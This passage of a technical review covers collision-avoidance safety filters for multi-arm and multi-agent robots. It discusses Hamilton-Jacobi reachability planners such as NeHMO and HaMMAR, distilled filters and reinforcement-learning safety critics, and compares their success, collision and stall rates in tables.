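Across four tasks on a real humanoid, steering raised the success rate by 32.5 percentage points and reduced unsafe interactions by 30.0 points. Deng and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee complete safety. They do not report how much it slows the arms, but calling the vision-language model again at each stage of a long task adds a delay.

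*One for All, All for One* (October 2026) coordinates single-arm planners with a network that learns such corrections in advance. Its main test with robot arms had 413 tasks for two simulated seven-joint arms among obstacles. A plan succeeded only if both arms reached their goals, stayed within their joint limits and avoided all collisions.

| Planner | Success | Median planning time |
|---|---|---|
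| Single-arm planners without steering | 11.4% | 0.193 s |
| Single-arm planners with collision guidance | 51.0% | 0.355 s |
| Planner trained on two arms, with guidance | 74.3% | 0.356 s |
| Single-arm planners with trained steering | 77.3% | 0.368 s |

Planning took about 0.18 seconds longer with trained steering than with no steering, but only 0.01 seconds longer than with ordinary guidance. These figures don't include the time the arms spend moving, which steering could increase. The success rate combines collisions with other failures, so it is unclear how many collisions trained steering prevented.

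Without retraining, the same network succeeded in 59.5% of tasks with three arms, 52.3% with four and 41.9% with five. That is about 84–85% per arm, compared with 88% with two arms, so most of the decline may be because more arms have to succeed at once. Generating four plans for each task instead of one raised success with five arms to 68.3%. A strict check before the arms move can reject the remaining bad plans, but each rejection causes a delay and may leave the arms without a plan.

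### When filters obstruct each other

A filter that works for two robots can fail with three. Suppose arm B is between arms A and C, which are both approaching it too fast to stop. B could avoid either one if the other were absent, but moving away from one takes it towards the other, so it cannot avoid both.

In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the "leaky corner" problem with simulated air taxis. Two aircraft with filters avoided each other, but when a third was added, the aircraft came too close even though every pair had started in a safe position. Conflicting corrections can also cause gridlock, in which the robots are safe but cannot continue their tasks.

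Unlike the air taxis, which cannot stop in flight, robot arms can stop, so slow-moving arms are probably more likely to end up in gridlock than in an unavoidable collision. Kiemel and Kröger's filter checks one braking movement for all the arms together. This avoids conflicts that separate checks can miss, but it requires central control.

Choi and colleagues penalised a robot during training when more than one neighbour was nearby and approaching, to try to teach it to avoid such situations. If a conflict still arose, a filter handled the most urgent neighbour first. In their drone tests, the penalty applied within 1 metre, twice the required safety distance.

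The filter also stayed off for the first half of training, and the safety distance then increased gradually from zero. This gave the robots time to learn their task before the filter restricted their movements. In tests with small Crazyflie drones and simulated air taxis, the method greatly reduced conflicts without much loss in travel time or distance. All the methods compared kept the drones safe, so the benefit in the drone tests was better performance.

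In a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Enhancing Safety and Performance in Multi-agent Systems and Soft Robots*, Choudhary (2025) also found that filters can make a team less effective. To counter this, Choudhary gives each robot's policy information about its neighbours' safety models, so that the robot disturbs their movements less. The hardware tests used a soft robotic limb with a separate filter, so they provide no evidence about interference between rigid arms.

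A joint filter can prevent conflicting corrections by choosing all the robots' actions at once, but it needs every robot's position and planned action and has to check every pair of robots. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that a joint filter for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between commands.

Removing the filter after training can be dangerous. When Gadipudi and colleagues did this with a soft actor-critic policy, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. The filter had replaced many different unsafe commands with the same safe action, so the critic could not learn which commands would have caused a collision.

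They therefore trained a policy on the corrected actions instead of the original commands. Because the filter had kept the robots out of danger, they also created artificial near-collisions and trained the policy to copy the filter's response to them. The finished policy takes only 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needs no communication.

Policies that observed only their surroundings ran without a filter for 1,800 test episodes and had no collisions, so their true collision rate in those scenes is probably below 0.2%. In the most crowded scene, with three robots and four obstacles, 95.4% of the robots reached their goals in the version with the simplest dynamics. An earlier method collided in 4.7% of episodes there, but none of its robots reached their goals.

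Gadipudi and colleagues tested disc-shaped robots in simulation and up to five real Crazyflie drones. Each pair of robots needs only one distance constraint, but two arms have many pairs of links that could touch. Copying a filter into a policy could therefore be much harder for arms.

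## Planning for the worst move of the other arm

A joint filter needs every arm's planned action. An arm that observes only its neighbour's posture can instead plan for the worst movement the neighbour could make. If it can avoid a collision in that case, it can avoid one whatever the neighbour does. NeHMO, a planner by Chen and colleagues, takes this approach. Its neural network learns a safety value, though not by reinforcement learning, and each arm uses that value to plan its own movements.

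### A game between two arms

Let x be the joint angles of both arms and l(x) the gap between them, which is positive when the arms are apart, zero when they touch and negative when their shapes overlap. One arm, the evader, chooses joint speeds u to keep the gap open, while the other, the pursuer, chooses joint speeds d to close it.

The value V(t, x) is the smallest gap between the arms from time t to a final time T if both play as well as they can. If V is positive, the evader can avoid contact until T whatever the pursuer does; otherwise, the pursuer can force contact. The zero level, where V = 0, is therefore the border between safe and unsafe states.

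Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the method of finding this border by solving an equation for V:

∂V/∂t + min{H, 0} = 0, with V(T, x) = l(x) and H = max_u min_d (∇V · ẋ).

At time T nothing more can happen, so the value is the gap at that moment. The equation works backwards from there to earlier times. H is the rate at which the value changes when both arms make their best moves. The equation takes the minimum with zero because V is the smallest gap, and a wide gap later doesn't undo an earlier collision.

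Suppose the evader and pursuer are two points on a line, 30 cm apart. The evader can move at 20 cm per second and the pursuer at 50. The evader's best move is to flee at full speed, but the pursuer can still close the gap by 30 cm per second.

| Time left | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 cm |
| 0.5 s | 15 cm |
| 1 s | 0 cm |
| 2 s | −30 cm |

The same starting position is safe for half a second but not for two seconds. If both points had the same top speed, the gap would never have to shrink, and the value would equal the gap at all times.

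But an arm can't retreat forever, because its base is bolted down. Suppose both points can move at 50 cm per second, but there is a wall 10 cm behind the evader. With one second left, the pursuer can advance 50 cm while the evader can retreat only 10 cm, so the value of a 30 cm gap is −10 cm.

A planner that checks only the gap over the next few moments can miss such traps. The 2025 paper *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* compared planners with and without a safety value, using a single simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee past an obstacle. The planner without the safety value had a rule against hitting the obstacle, but it planned only a short way ahead and ended up in a state where it could no longer obey the rule.

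### Learning the value from half the data

Conventional solvers divide the possible states into a grid, which works for up to about five dimensions, according to *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023), but two six-joint arms have 12. DeepReach, an earlier method, replaces the grid with a neural network. It picks random states and times, measures how far the network's output violates the equation, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. The training requires no rewards or recorded movements.

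Chen and colleagues made two changes. First, they write the value as

V(t, x) = l(x) + R(t, x),

so the network has to learn only R, the part that depends on the time left. In the first example on the line, R is −30 cm for each remaining second. For the arms, a separately trained network supplies l, because the exact gap between two complicated shapes is hard to compute.

The second change uses symmetry to train on only one state from each pair of mirror images. Mirroring the scene leaves the gap and the available joint speeds unchanged, so the value stays the same too. To get the value of the state left out of training, the planner first reflects the scene. For two UR5 arms, a common six-joint model, this means replacing the first joint angle q₁ of each arm with π − q₁ and reversing the sign of the other five angles.

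Using symmetry halves the training data needed, with little or no loss of accuracy. For two simple arms with two links each, where a grid solver can compute the correct answer, the average error was 0.010 with 40 million examples and symmetry, the same as with 80 million examples and no symmetry.

### How the value limits each movement

Each arm plans a short way ahead and then plans again:

1. It observes the postures of all the arms.
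2. It uses the slope of V to predict each neighbour's most dangerous movement during the planning period.
3. It looks for joint speeds that bring it closer to its goal, subject to V(T − t_safe, x¹, xⁱ) > ε for every neighbour i at the end of that period.
4. If it finds none in time, it makes the most evasive movement available.

Here x¹ is the arm's own posture, xⁱ is the neighbour's, and ε is a safety margin. The constraint requires that, after the planned movement, the arm can still avoid each neighbour for another t_safe seconds. It applies to each neighbour separately, so it can miss conflicts among three arms, as pairwise filters can.

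### The two-arm trials

Chen and colleagues tested NeHMO on 100 simulated tasks with two UR5 arms whose bases were 60 cm apart. They compared it with the reinforcement-learning policy of Ha and colleagues, which learned from a team reward and a planner's demonstrations. They also compared it with CHOMP, which plans both arms' whole paths centrally, and with a naive planner, which sends each arm towards its goal as if the other were absent. The table includes path lengths from both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper.

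| Planner | Success | Collisions | Neither | Path, 2026 | Path, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeHMO | 92% | 2% | 6% | 8.5 rad | 4.0 rad |
| Ha and colleagues | 79% | 13% | 8% | 4.7 rad | 3.9 rad |
| CHOMP | 86% | 14% | 0% | 6.7 rad | 3.7 rad |
| NeHMO's planner with a DeepReach value | 66% | 34% | 0% | 6.2 rad | 3.8 rad |
| Naive planner | 66% | 34% | 0% | 6.2 rad | 3.8 rad |

NeHMO's collision rate is about three standard errors below those of CHOMP and the learned policy, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Its six-percentage-point lead over CHOMP in success rate is less certain. The planner that used the original DeepReach value did no better than the naive one. A version of NeHMO without symmetry but with twice the data did about as well as the full version, with 90% success and 3% collisions.

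In the 2026 figures, NeHMO's paths are 27% longer than CHOMP's and 81% longer than those of the learned policy from Ha and colleagues. The second comparison is misleading because the planners treat joint angles differently. A joint at 170° can reach −170° by turning 20° forwards, but NeHMO and CHOMP compare the raw numbers and may turn it 340° backwards. The learned policy doesn't have this problem. It also aims for a gripper pose instead of a particular set of joint angles, so it can use whichever suitable posture is closest.

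For the 2025 version, Chen and colleagues restricted the joints so that CHOMP and NeHMO had to take routes through the shared space, but lifted the restriction when they measured path length. The success and collision rates are the same in both versions. In the 2025 version, NeHMO's paths were only 8% longer than CHOMP's and 3% longer than the learned policy's.

The averages also cover only successful trials, and NeHMO succeeded in more trials than the naive planner. If it solved the same 66 trials as the naive planner with paths of the same average length, its other 26 successes would have to average 14.3 rad to produce the 2026 figure, so harder trials probably don't explain the whole difference. To produce the 2025 figure, they would have to average only 4.5 rad, compared with 3.8 for the 66 shared trials, and harder trials alone could explain that. The extra distance from planning for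 the worst case could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about a quarter of the path length.

The learned policy's 79% success rate is best compared with the 87.6% that Ha and colleagues reported for two arms on hard tasks, because bases 60 cm apart make a task hard by their measure of overlap. Their average of 94.3% for two arms comes mostly from easy tasks. The difference between 79% and 87.6% is about two standard errors, and it may come from how the two groups chose starts and goals.

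The policy also needs less than a millisecond to choose a movement, compared with 36 milliseconds for NeHMO. CHOMP takes 570 milliseconds, but it plans the entire path at once.

### Avoided collisions that become unfinished trials

Most of NeHMO's trials that ended with neither a success nor a collision were probably stalls. Chen and colleagues report that the arms can get stuck when their goals are close together. The line example suggests why. If an arm must be able to avoid a neighbour for one second while the neighbour closes the gap at 30 cm per second, it has to stay more than 30 cm away. It therefore cannot reach a target 20 cm from the neighbour, even if the neighbour has finished its work and stopped. With a half-second limit, the arm could reach the target but would have less protection if the neighbour moved.

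As Chen and colleagues added arms around a central one, stalls rose from 6% of trials with two arms to 9% with three and 26% with five. CHOMP never stalled, but it collided in 32% of trials with three arms and 68% with five.

*Manifold-constrained Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes HaMMAR, which has the same problem. HaMMAR extends NeHMO to tasks that restrict how an arm may move, such as keeping a cup upright. The next table compares both systems with planners that ignore the other arms. Every trial with those planners ended in success or a collision, with none left unfinished.

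| Test | Collisions, without → with value | Success, without → with value | Unfinished with value | Avoided collisions that became successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeHMO, two arms | 34% → 2% | 66% → 92% | 6% | 81% |
| NeHMO, three arms | 41% → 5% | 59% → 86% | 9% | 75% |
| NeHMO, five arms | 62% → 8% | 38% → 66% | 26% | 52% |
| HaMMAR, carrying objects | 32% → 0% | 68% → 85% | 15% | 53% |
| HaMMAR, holding cups | 33% → 2% | 67% → 82% | 16% | 48% |
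| HaMMAR, crossing a doorway | 91% → 1% | 9% → 71% | 28% | 69% |

The last column divides the increase in successes by the drop in collisions. The five-arm NeHMO test had 54 fewer collisions but only 28 more successes per 100 trials, so unfinished trials rose by 26, nearly half the drop in collisions. These are net figures, since the safety value may also have stopped some trials that would have succeeded without it. With five arms holding cups, HaMMAR succeeded in 57 of 100 trials, collided in 4 and left 39 unfinished.

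Training the network better probably wouldn't remove these stalls. In the 2025 version of NeHMO, Chen and colleagues also tested discs moving on a plane. All the discs had the same speed limits, so the value for each pair was the gap between them and the network had nothing to learn. No discs collided, but 15% of trials with 8 discs, 19% with 16 and 19% with 32 remained unfinished.

ORCA, a method in which all the discs follow the same avoidance rule, also had no collisions, but it finished 97–100% of trials and its paths were about 4–6% shorter. The stalls therefore seem to come mostly from planning without cooperation, because each disc guards against an attack that no other disc will make. Arms that share their plans or follow a common rule could avoid some of this waste, but they would be less protected if one of them broke the rule.

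### A neighbour that ignores the rules

Chen and colleagues tested that protection by pairing a UR5 arm with a Kinova Gen3, a different model. They chose only start and goal positions for which the arms would collide if they moved straight from one to the other.

| UR5 | Kinova | Success | Collisions | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| NeHMO | NeHMO | 79% | 6% | 15% |
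| NeHMO | Naive | 47% | 39% | 14% |

With only one careful arm, the pair avoided 61% of the collisions, but the remaining 39% is far from safe. Some of these may have been impossible to prevent, because the Kinova sometimes hit the base of the UR5, which can't move out of the way. The correct value would be zero or negative in any state where the Kinova had time to hit the base, so the theory doesn't guarantee safety there. Other collisions may have come from errors in the learned value. Chen and colleagues don't say how many were of each kind.

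### Why the learned value carries no guarantee

The safety guarantee holds for the exact solution of the equation. A network only approximates that solution, and near the zero level a small error can change the value's sign. If the true value is −1 cm and the network's estimate is 2 cm too high, the planner treats an unsafe state as safe. Nobody can measure these errors directly for two six-joint arms, because no solver can compute the correct answer in 12 dimensions. The gap l also comes from a network, which adds its own errors.

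To remedy this, Chen and colleagues propose either certifying the finished network mathematically or setting the margin ε by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a sample of test cases to limit how often a prediction will be wrong. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies conformal prediction to learned values of this kind.

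For example, a researcher could simulate random states that the network rates as safe and raise ε until hardly any of them led to a collision. If none of 1,000 such states did, the true share of states leading to a collision would be below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound would apply only to states drawn the same way and to the simulated opponents. A larger ε would also keep the arms further apart and probably cause more stalls.

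The paper suggests making the planner less cautious by computing plans faster, so that each arm spends less time assuming the other will try to hit it. It also suggests modeling the other arm as pursuing its own goal in the game instead of trying to collide, and adding priorities or a separate method to resolve deadlocks.

### Safety values in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can learn a similar value from trial movements in a simulator, without equations for how the robot moves. An ordinary critic adds up rewards. A safety critic instead learns to match

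(1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), max_a Q(s′, a)},

where h is the present gap. The minimum makes the critic keep track of the smallest gap ahead. As *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains, the discount factor γ is necessary because without it, repeated updates may not settle on the correct values.

Discounting also makes distant danger look smaller. Suppose a gap shrinks by 2 cm per step and nothing can stop the arm before it overlaps an obstacle by 2 cm. The undiscounted value is −2 cm throughout. With γ = 0.9, the value is still +0.6 cm when the gap is 8 cm and becomes negative only at 6 cm, three steps before contact. A filter that intervenes when the value falls below zero would therefore react too late.

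*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) used this discount factor with soft actor-critic to train one safety filter for several two-arm robots. When the critic's value for a planned action is negative, a separate safety policy takes over for that step. The paper tested the filter in simulation on five tasks, such as stacking blocks, with a drinks carton as an obstacle that the original planner ignored.

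| | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.1% | 32.2% |
| Filter, robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% |
| Filter, a robot left out of training | 49.8% | 29.4% |

Here the filter reduced both collisions and success. In at least 36.5% of filtered trials on the robots used in training, the robot avoided the carton but didn't complete the task. The collisions were with a stationary carton, not between arms, so the results are little evidence of how the filter would handle a worst-case neighbour. The whole calculation also takes 73 milliseconds, longer than the 40 milliseconds between commands to the simulated robot.

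Some of the lost success may come from how such filters switch between a task policy and a safety policy. Nakamura, Bishop, Man and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that abrupt switching can harm performance. A smoother correction needs accurate values for the task policy's actions, but a critic trained only on the safety policy's movements estimates those values poorly.

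*Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) uses a less pessimistic critic for a single arm. The critic estimates the discounted probability that the arm's usual controller will break a safety limit. If a neighbour moved into the arm's path in only 1% of similar situations, this estimate would be at most 0.01. The same situation would count as unsafe under a worst-case value if the arm could not escape. The less pessimistic critic should cause fewer needless stops, but it offers less protection against behaviour that was rare in training.

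*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the worst-case opponent and uses reinforcement learning to train it together with a safety policy and a critic. This produces a filter that corrects the robot's task policy. One of the test problems is a competitive "touchdown game", where an opponent may try to get in the way. Two arms on the same job have no reason to obstruct each other, so training against a hostile opponent could make them more cautious than the job requires.
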